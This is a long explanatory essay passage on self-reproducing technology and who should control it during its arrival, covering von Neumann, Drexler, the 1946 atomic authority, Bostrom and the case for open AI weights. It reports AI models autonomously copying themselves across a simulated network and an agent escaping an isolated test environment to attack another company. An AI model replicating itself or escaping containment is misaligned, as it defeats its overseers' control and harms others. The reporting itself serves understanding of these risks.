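# Who should hold self-reproducing technology while it arrives: collective control, individual control and the concentration of power

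## What self-reproducing technology is and why it matters who holds it

Self-reproducing technology makes working copies of itself, or of the means to build itself, with little or no human labour. Bacteria engineered to produce a drug fit this definition because the cells divide without help. An AI program that could install itself on new computers and keep running there would also fit, as would a factory whose robots could build and equip a second factory. A printing press does not fit because people have to build each new press.

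The words "little or no human labour" matter because the need for workers affects how fast the machines can multiply. Machine tools have long been able to make machine tools. About a dozen different machines can together cut nearly every part they contain. But people plan the cuts and fit the parts together, so this kind of industry grows only as fast as it can find workers. Once the machines need no workers, growth depends on their own output, and a small stock of them could become a very large one within years or even months.

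Someone will have such technology first. The transition is the period when only some actors have it and the rules for it are still unsettled. A holder is any person or body able to direct the technology. An early holder might grow so strong that the rest of the world could no longer stop or replace it. This danger is called concentration of power. If the technology instead spreads to everyone (proliferation), any one person might use it against the rest. How serious either danger is depends on how the technology works, how much of it exists and how fast it could grow.

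### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first detailed account of machine reproduction in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Arthur Burks completed the book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, after von Neumann's death and published it in 1966. Machine reproduction posed a puzzle because a machine that builds a copy of itself from a complete plan seems to need a plan that contains a copy of the plan, which must contain another copy, and so on without end.

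Von Neumann's machine has four parts. The constructor can read any description and build the thing described out of loose components. The copier can duplicate any description without acting on it. The controller switches the other two on in the right order. The description is a tape with instructions for building a constructor, a copier and a controller, and it contains nothing about the tape itself. Reproduction then takes three steps:

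1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine and sets it going.

The new machine is identical to the old one and can repeat the process. The plans don't have to nest endlessly because the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy. Living cells use DNA in the same way, although nobody knew its structure when von Neumann gave his lectures.

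Any change to the tape passes to all later generations, so a person who can edit it can influence every descendant. Von Neumann also allowed the tape to describe extra equipment that plays no part in reproduction. The machine copies this equipment along with itself, whether it is a water pump or a gun.

Von Neumann's scheme is logically complete, but it doesn't settle how to build a physical machine that reproduces itself. His first version drew on a "sea" of ready-made spare parts, and the first full implementation, which Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995, exists only as a pattern on a simulated grid. A physical machine needs a source of materials, parts, energy and control. If people still supply any of these, its reproduction is only partial.

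### Drexler's assemblers and "gray goo"

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, described an alarming form of self-reproducing technology. He imagined assemblers, molecular-scale machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, by placing molecules one at a time. In his illustration, a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals copies itself in a thousand seconds, and the number of replicators keeps doubling at that rate. After ten hours there are more than 68 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the chemicals would run out long before then.

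Drexler used the term "gray goo" for an accident with uncontained replicators. If they were tough enough to survive in the open and could feed on ordinary living matter, they might outcompete real bacteria and destroy the biosphere in days.

Drexler later concluded that nobody needs to build swarms of tiny replicators. His *Nanosystems* (1992) describes desktop factories in which specialised machines sit in fixed positions and pass parts along conveyors. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, defended this design in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that such swarms would be a needlessly complicated and inefficient way to manufacture anything, and that a machine taken out of a desktop factory would stop working. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit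 anything resembling a dangerous free-living replicator. They worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build than replicators and would attract more money, and they treated the whole problem as one of military competition and arms control.

This retreat was narrower than the headlines suggested. A production system that can rapidly and cheaply add to its own capacity still multiplies, even when each machine in it is fixed in place. Drexler's later design removes most of the risk of a runaway accident, but it leaves the risk that an owner will choose to keep expanding, so from then on the more important question was who would own the factories.

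### What existed by late 2026

Drexler's assemblers still exist only as designs. Discussion now centres on software agents, factories and robots, and engineered organisms. These differ greatly in how closely they meet the definition.

An AI model is a set of files, so copying it is the easy part of reproduction. The model must also find a computer to run the copy on, start it there and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to establish themselves on new machines and stay there. The tests were simplified, and the institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues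 (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed two studies of autonomous replication, found that their results conflicted, and rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about later ones.

Newer results are stronger. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an October test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a simulated network of eight machines, one of the larger open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic's researchers expected a small model to match the larger one by the end of 2026. They thought such a program would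 be slow for a computer worm, needing a few days to double the number of machines it had infected, but that defenders would struggle to remove it completely.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. The objection seems right, but a model can now carry out the whole process when nobody resists. How it would do against defended machines is still unclear.

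Building a better successor is a different task from making a copy. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic described this as movement toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design, build and train their successors on their own. It had not yet reached that point. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected that if it did, the pace of development would depend almost entirely on the supply of computing power, and human engineers would move to oversight and checking. People would still have to make the chips and build the data centres, at least until robots could.

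Robots could not reproduce themselves without human labour in 2026. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Arms already help to make other robots, but people put up the buildings, install and test the equipment and staff the lines. Denain and Rivière estimated that making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory, with 40,000 workers to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Robots would have to replace nearly all of these people to reproduce on their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, name control and cost as the main barriers. They judged general-purpose robots in 2025 to be about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly.

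Engineered organisms are already in wide commercial use. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, date the first case to 1982, when Eli Lilly began making human insulin with engineered bacteria. Other drugs followed, including human growth hormone. The cells copy themselves, needing only nutrients and suitable conditions, while people design the genetic change, put it into the cell, tend the cultures and keep them contained. AI is lowering the skill barrier to this work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were several times more likely to write a feasible plan for difficult laboratory work than those using only the internet.

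Biological systems can reproduce themselves, but the range of things they can make is limited. A bacterium cannot build a power station, for example. Industry can make a much wider range of things but still depends on workers. Software is advancing fastest, but it cannot make the hardware it runs on.

### What doubling does to a late starter

Suppose one tonne of machinery can build another tonne in a month, and its owner uses all the new machinery to build more. After *n* months the owner has 2ⁿ tonnes. The table compares this owner with two rivals who start later, each with one tonne of identical machinery.

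| Months since the leader began | Leader | Rival who starts 3 months late | Rival who starts 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 tonnes | 128 tonnes | nothing yet |
| 20 | about 1 million tonnes | about 131,000 tonnes | 256 tonnes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion tonnes | about 137 billion tonnes | about 268 million tonnes |

The rival who starts three months late stays at one-eighth of the leader's size for as long as both keep doubling, but the gap grows from 896 tonnes at month 10 to more than 917,000 at month 20. If the doubling time is *T* and the delay is *d*, the leader is 2^(d/T) times as large as the rival. A head start therefore has to be measured in doublings. A two-year lead makes the leader four times as large if machinery doubles yearly, and almost 17 million times as large if it doubles monthly.

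A rival can make up for a three-month delay by starting with eight tonnes instead of one. It could also catch up with better machinery, drawing level a year after the leader began if its stock doubled every three-quarters of a month. But if large stocks grew faster per tonne than small ones, the ratio of the leader's stock to the rival's would increase.

The monthly figure is an illustration, and most estimates for heavy industry are slower. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables of the equipment each industry owns. He assumed that robots and chips built by the economy itself replace human workers and that output is reinvested in new capacity, then calculated the maximum growth rate with a method that also comes from von Neumann. At that rate, output doubled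 about once a year. With construction delays included, it still doubled in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range, from months to a few years.

Binder's result assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do at a competitive price, which no system could do by late 2026. It also describes an automated economy that is already running. Building that economy would be slower. In his model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Denain and Rivière's figures are consistent with that slow start. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Together, the estimates suggest that people could see an industrial lead forming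 over a period of years, though a lead in software might come with much less warning.

### What ends the growth

A stock of machinery cannot keep doubling for long. The machinery in the example would outweigh the Earth by month 73 if it kept doubling, but in practice some input would run short far earlier.

Limited energy slows growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and he estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. He is less worried about minerals, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without holding back the rest of the economy. A single scarce material can still limit growth in a particular place. A 1980 NASA summer study designed a factory that would expand across the Moon using lunar soil. Its growth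 was limited most by chlorine, which is very rare there and was needed to extract aluminium.

The machines also need some parts that they cannot copy. The designers of the lunar factory thought it might be practical to ship microchips from Earth, and compared them to vitamins. For humanoid robots, the scarce part is currently the precision reducer, a gear unit that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's existing output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the number made in 2025, though they expect suppliers to expand. AI software depends on advanced chips, which it cannot copy.

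This dependence gives outsiders some power over the owner, because whoever supplies the missing part can withhold it. Freitas and Merkle recommend building it in, so that a replicator stops unless it receives an ingredient that does not occur in nature or instructions broadcast from outside.

Limits on resources also affect whether a late starter can catch up. If each side has its own land, energy and materials, the leader's growth levels off and the rival can reach the same size a little later. But the leader may have taken most of the supply by the time the rival needs it if both draw on the same one.

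### Four things that "holding" can mean

People who argue over who should hold a technology often have different powers in mind. The insulin bacteria are a useful example for distinguishing these powers.

- Using the technology means putting it to work or having what it makes. A patient gets the insulin and never needs the bacteria.
- Copying or altering it means being able to make another working copy, or to change the description from which the copies grow. The company that keeps the bacterial strain can do this.
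- Setting its rules means deciding who may use, copy or alter it, and for what. Drug regulators have this power over insulin, although they make none.
- Stopping others means being able to prevent or end someone else's use, whether by force or by cutting off something they need. A government that can close the plant has this power.

Different actors can hold these four powers. Customers can use a hosted AI model while the company keeps its files. In 2026 the US government restricted access to a model it had not built when it temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a case Binder mentions. Releasing a model's weights gives anyone with suitable hardware the power to copy and alter it. It also weakens the power to set rules because, as Nolan points out, no company controls where such models run.

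Five answers to the question of who should hold self-reproducing technology during the transition divide these powers in different ways:

- Under collective control, a public body answerable to many people makes the decisions about it.
- Under individual control, each person has their own copy and directs it as they choose.
- Under divided control, several bodies hold it, each able to check the others and none able to rule them.
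- Under wide use with restricted making, everyone may use it but few may build or alter it, an arrangement with roots in Drexler's proposals for assemblers with built-in limits.
- Under control by one holder or a small group, a single actor or a few allies keep it and have the means to stop everyone else.

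## The case for collective control by a public authority

Supporters of a public authority hope it could guard against both proliferation and the concentration of power. It would be strong enough to stop the few who would use a dangerous technology to kill, and it would answer to many people, who could replace its leaders if those leaders abused their power.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the most careful argument that somebody needs the power to stop others from using dangerous technology. In 1946, American officials drew up a detailed plan for a public body with this power over the atomic bomb.

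### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black one because of luck more than wise policy.

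His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, governments could not have collected all the glass and metal. They could not have kept the method secret for long either, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

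The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

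- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act for money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

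His argument has four steps:

1. Continued invention may well produce a black ball.
2. In the semi-anarchic condition, somebody would then use it with devastating results.
3. Narrower precautions cannot reliably prevent this.
4. General protection therefore requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom leaves the first step open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn holds no black ball. The second can hold in several ways. The danger comes from individuals when destruction is easy, and from governments when striking first brings a large advantage, since they may attack for fear of being attacked. It can also come from millions of people who each gain a little from something that in total ruins everyone, as in a much worse version of global warming. Self-reproducing technology could create at least the first two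 dangers. One person might release an engineered pathogen, and two states with factories that build factories might each fear that the other would end up with more weapons.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Restricting materials doesn't help if they are already everywhere. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom thinks that even halving the number of such people might cut the risk from easy destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this may only buy time.

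Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what full preventive policing could look like. Everyone wears a device around their neck that has cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with states. A world body could order all of them to give up a weapon, inspect them, and perhaps keep its own arsenal in case one cheated. Both systems would take years to build, but a disaster might come with only days of warning, so Bostrom doubts that the world can safely wait until it sees the danger before building them.

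He doesn't recommend either system. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason to build up these capacities, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Opposing arguments, which he mostly leaves aside, might outweigh it. He adds that a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution in an emergency. His argument therefore supports giving someone the power to stop others, but it doesn't show that whoever holds this power should answer to the public. The case for a public authority also needs an argument about how the power could be abused and a design that could prevent that abuse.

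### The atomic authority of 1946

In January 1946 the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the bomb. The US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to prepare a policy. The result, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's consultants and, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), was the report's main author.

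The committee thought that no inspectorate could reliably check whether nations were keeping a promise to use their own uranium mines and reactors peacefully, because inspectors would have to work out whether each lawful operation had an unlawful purpose. It therefore proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. A uranium mine run by anyone else would then be illegal whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would only have to find it.

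| Activity | Who would carry it out | The Authority's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Own or lease the deposits, and own the refineries and stockpiles |
| Making material that could go into bombs | The Authority | Own and run the reactors and separation plants |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Do the work itself, to stay ahead of any cheat |
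| Running research reactors and safer power reactors | Nations and private bodies | Approve designs, license the reactors, lease the fuel and visit the sites |
| Other atomic research | Nations, universities and companies | Encourage it, with moderate controls where needed |

The leased fuel would be "denatured", treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would also do its own research. The committee reasoned that only an agency at the front of the field would recognise a new danger, and that good scientists would rather join such an agency than a police force.

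The planners also tried to limit the Authority's power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would have kept as much work as possible in national and private hands, and a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would have supervised the Authority much as congressional committees supervise American agencies. Because the Authority could not have defended its plants against the country around them, it would have spread plants and stockpiles among the nations. A government that seized the plants on its soil would have alarmed the other nations, which would have had similar plants, and it would have needed a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The Authority would have set the rules and held the means of production, but in the last resort the other states would have had to stop a violator.

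President Truman chose the financier and statesman Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties for violations. He named five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and interference with the Authority's work, and insisted that no country be able to use a veto to protect itself from punishment for them. Otherwise, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could block a penalty. Baruch argued that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left too little time for debate. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

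Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty banning atomic weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He also refused any change to the veto, according to OSTI's *International control*. Each country was asking the other to give up its protection first. Baruch's plan would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States still had the bomb, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were building any. The Soviets were doing so, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

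At the end of the year, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The quarrel over the veto was probably not the only reason the plan failed, and a gentler clause on punishment would have removed only one of several obstacles. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined". The two powers expected different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had, and Oppenheimer later called the American plan "a negotiating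 position, not a basis for agreement". Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Even a signed treaty would have run into trouble, because the planners believed that good uranium ore was rare enough for one body to control. By the 1950s, Summerscales explains, prospectors had found so much that owning the mines was no longer practical.

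The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, got a smaller role. It inspects and regulates the world's nuclear industry but does not own it. This weaker system kept the number of holders of nuclear weapons small, though it did much less to limit what those holders built. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom wrote that only nine states had nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group was believed ever to have had one. But the superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, and some countries, including India and Pakistan, turned peaceful nuclear aid into weapons programmes.

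### A security regime for replicators

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland applied the problem to self-reproducing machines in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He assumed that several countries would develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time, since a large lead would be very expensive to gain. If their machines could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, a country could turn most of its available materials into weapons within about a day. For each generation of copying that a rival fell behind, it would have roughly half as many weapons. Both sides would feel pressure to begin arming early, and then to attack before the other drew ahead.

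Gubrud thought this would undo the stability of the Cold War, in which neither superpower could gain much by rushing. He concluded that the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Nations would give up independent armed confrontation but keep their own laws and customs; he did not want a world government. As first steps he suggested a ban on weapons in orbit, an agreed division of resources in space and at sea, and further nuclear disarmament. Countries would also let their treaty partners monitor them, mainly for masses of weapons and the facilities to produce them, which are easier to see than research.

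The strength of this argument depends on the doubling time. If the technology doubled every fifteen minutes, a delay of one afternoon would be decisive. If automated industry doubles about once a year, as Binder estimated, a country that starts six months late has about 70% as much industry as its rival, and inspectors have months to notice a build-up. Gubrud recognised that fully automated factories without molecular machines would copy themselves much more slowly. Slow doubling weakens his case for a single regime but makes that regime easier to run.

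Drexler had suggested a narrower group in *Engines of Creation*. He hoped cooperating democracies would reach the technology first and use their lead to build defences, including the automated systems he called active shields. Such a group would be far easier to assemble than a universal authority, because its members already trust one another to some degree. But it would answer only to its members' citizens, and to everyone else it would look like a small group of holders with a decisive advantage.

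### Ownership and votes in an international AI project

Anyone designing an international AI authority has to decide who owns the machines and how the members vote. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill suggested in 2025 that such a project could copy Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted according to the size of their ownership shares. The United States began with about 61% but needed some votes from other members to carry major decisions. Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states pay according to national income and have one vote each.

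Votes by share give the leading country a reason to join, since it keeps most of the control it already has. The other members gain income, information and some ability to block decisions, but they could not direct the project against the leader's wishes. Equal votes come closer to collective control, but they would require the leading country to let much smaller ones outvote it on a matter it considers vital to its security. The Soviet Union refused to accept roughly this in 1946.

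An AI authority would also need something to control in place of uranium. Advanced chips are the obvious choice, since AI software cannot make its own. But the 1946 planners could treat every private uranium mine as a danger signal because uranium had few other uses, whereas data centres have many. An authority that owned all the large data centres would be running much of the world's computing. If it left them in private hands, it would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation inside the same building, which is the kind of inspection that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee thought unworkable.

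Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. AI is already valuable across the economy, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. Additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while nobody can yet see a point at which more AI stops being useful. A government would therefore give up more by joining an AI authority than it would have by joining a nuclear one in 1946.

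Some writers conclude that the world should pursue less ambitious controls. The blogger Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, still supports international governance of AI, but argues that it should be designed to make giving up authority politically easier for countries. Partial measures suit a technology that does limited damage when a few people evade them, but they offer less protection against a true black ball, where one evader may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

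### Refusing to build

Governments could also use collective control to decide that nobody will have a technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this case in the magazine essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy (2000) feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected Drexler's active shields because he thought a shield strong enough to work might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He argued that the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

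Joy's main precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but others could then duplicate them easily, so the United States was safer without them. International conventions followed, against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy read the 1946 plan as another case of relinquishment, because nations would have handed their atomic weapons work to an agency.

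Relinquishment would need an authority too, because someone has to check that everyone complies. Joy expected the checks to resemble those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks and commercial laboratories. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong ethical code and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

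The history of biological weapons gives him less support than he claimed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The United States had also given up weapons it thought it could do without. Governments and companies expect enormous profits from AI and robotics, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. Bostrom accepts only limited relinquishment. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could not make up for bombs being easier to build.

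In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) replied to Joy by accusing him of "tunnel vision", meaning that he predicted the future from a technology alone and left out the society around it. In the 1990s both supporters and opponents of genetically modified food thought its spread was unstoppable, but protesters, regulators and shoppers stopped much of it within a few years. Thomas Malthus had made the same kind of mistake about human reproduction. He expected the population to be 256 times larger by 2000, and it grew about sixfold. Brown and Duguid held his error partly responsible for harsh laws against the poor, and warned that exaggerated fears of technology could similarly lead people to give up civil liberties.

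Brown and Duguid also argued that every replicator needs a suitable environment, which people can change, as they did when they used sanitation and quarantine against disease. Early artificial replicators would be weak and would depend on special conditions that their makers control. Brown and Duguid wanted new public institutions to manage this, comparable to those created for industry around 1900 and for atomic energy after the Second World War.

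Brown and Duguid's technical forecasts have aged badly. They thought computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old. Their point about environments has held up better for machines than for software. A robot factory needs land, power and imported parts, and a government can cut these off. An AI program that spreads between everyday devices runs in an environment that billions of people depend on and nobody could simply switch off. Brown and Duguid showed that societies can slow a technology without giving up the knowledge behind it. But modified food was slowed by a public that could see the product and refuse to buy it, and the public could not do that with a secret military project.

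### What could go wrong with the authority

Bostrom himself raises the objection that an authority strong enough to stop everyone else would attract anyone who wanted to rule. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", the danger that a later government could switch on surveillance equipment that had been left unused.

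He replies that designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and could have it release only the information that an investigation needs. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The 1946 planners planned to scatter the atomic plants geographically so that no seizure would bring a quick advantage. That safeguard would protect factories better than software. Seizing an atomic plant would have given the world at least several months' warning, but a faction inside an AI authority could copy a model's files in hours, perhaps without anyone noticing. The authority's own staff would therefore need much closer supervision than Acheson and Lilienthal's committee planned.

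In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. He has also argued that a world government could lead to collective suicide. In his view, societies, like people, occasionally fall into destructive moods. When one nation does so, the rest of the world survives and can learn from the disaster. Under a world government, one bad period could ruin everyone, and over a long enough future such a period becomes likely.

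This is a serious argument against a government that decides everything. It is weaker against an authority with one narrow task, such as Gubrud's regime. Bostrom's case, likewise, supports only suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns and settling disputes that could devastate civilisation. It is difficult to keep the task narrow once the authority has the means to enforce it.

Hanson also assumes that a nation that turns destructive mainly destroys itself. In that case, having separate nations does limit the harm from any one nation's mistakes. But if each nation could destroy the whole world, having more of them would increase the chance of disaster. How well dividing control protects people therefore depends on how much damage one holder can do and how many holders would do it.

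A public authority would also have to justify disarming everyone else. It would take powers away from states and people, including people who never threatened anyone, and billions would have no real say in its creation. Bostrom notes that people may see a global body as less legitimate than their own government because it is more remote. He replies that people who value national independence could still reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as nuclear war. His reply holds only if the danger is real and nothing milder would prevent it, so the authority's legitimacy rests partly on a disputed forecast.

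The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have transferred only the dangerous activities from nations to an international Authority. Nations would have kept the right to use atomic energy and a share in overseeing the Authority. An authority for self-reproducing technology could likewise give everyone the technology's products while keeping the means of reproduction to itself. People would still depend on the authority for those products, so they would need an enforceable right to them. Without that right, the authority could cut off its critics.

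The last danger is war before the authority is in place. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment that no country could veto, but punishing the Soviet Union could easily have meant fighting it. Treaty terms reported in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* included the suggestion that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. A country that expects inspectors to take away its lead may also be tempted to use it first. Gubrud thought that a government with a clear advantage would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order or face armed rivals.

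Supporters answer that countries should begin early and proceed in stages. Gubrud expected monitoring to be much easier to agree on in peacetime than in the middle of an arms race. Baruch's plan had the United States hand over control step by step as the Authority grew. A slow treaty on atomic bombs left the balance between the two sides fairly stable from month to month, but if machines double every year, a leader's advantage in tonnes over a rival growing at the same rate quadruples during a two-year negotiation. A staged treaty would therefore have to limit growth from its first stage, before the inspectors were fully in place, and the leader would have to accept the limit when it had the most to gain by refusing.

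## The case for handing it to individuals

Supporters of individual control object to a public authority because everyone else would have to trust whoever ran it. They would instead give each person a copy of the technology, so that nobody could rule the rest by monopolising it. People could also meet their own needs, which they know better than any central planner. And billions of independent users would probably find the technology's faults, and defences against its misuse, sooner than one organisation's staff.

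Most people who argue for individual control have AI in mind. It is the easiest self-reproducing technology to give away, because copying a model's files costs almost nothing. A household with a factory that builds factories would need land, energy and materials, and one with an engineered organism might endanger its neighbours by accident. Arguments that work for AI may therefore fail for the other two.

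### Howard's case against licensing

In 2023 researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models, and possibly licences for developing them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, replied that this could make the world more dangerous. His reply is an early and unusually full statement of the case for individual control.

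Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee an AI model will never do harm, because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But staff at the company that built the model still have full access to it. They can retrain it for any purpose, study its workings and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over people who have only the chatbot keeps growing.

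Howard thought this gap could not last if AI became very powerful. Criminals would steal the files. Rich organisations would pay the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a leading model. Ambitious people would work their way into the companies, or onto the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world.

He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive equipment would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need an audit first. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than policing every computer. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) he added that the big companies mostly offer their models as services and release very few of them. A law against releasing models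 would therefore burden the people who share them and barely affect the biggest companies.

Some of this has aged badly. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally escaped an environment meant to be isolated and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Howard also thought society had plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too low now. His main point has held up better. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write most of the company's code, which is the kind of advantage he expected insiders to gain.

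### Open weights

Howard's alternative was to let everyone have the full model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can inspect it, retrain it and run it in private. They can keep it if the company closes, raises its prices or falls under the control of a hostile government. Companies can also demand less of users who can leave.

Supporters also think open models are safer, by analogy with open-source software, where many outsiders look for flaws and anyone can fix them. Mark Zuckerberg writes in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. This was apparently the same attack, in which case open models helped repair damage caused by one company's closed model.

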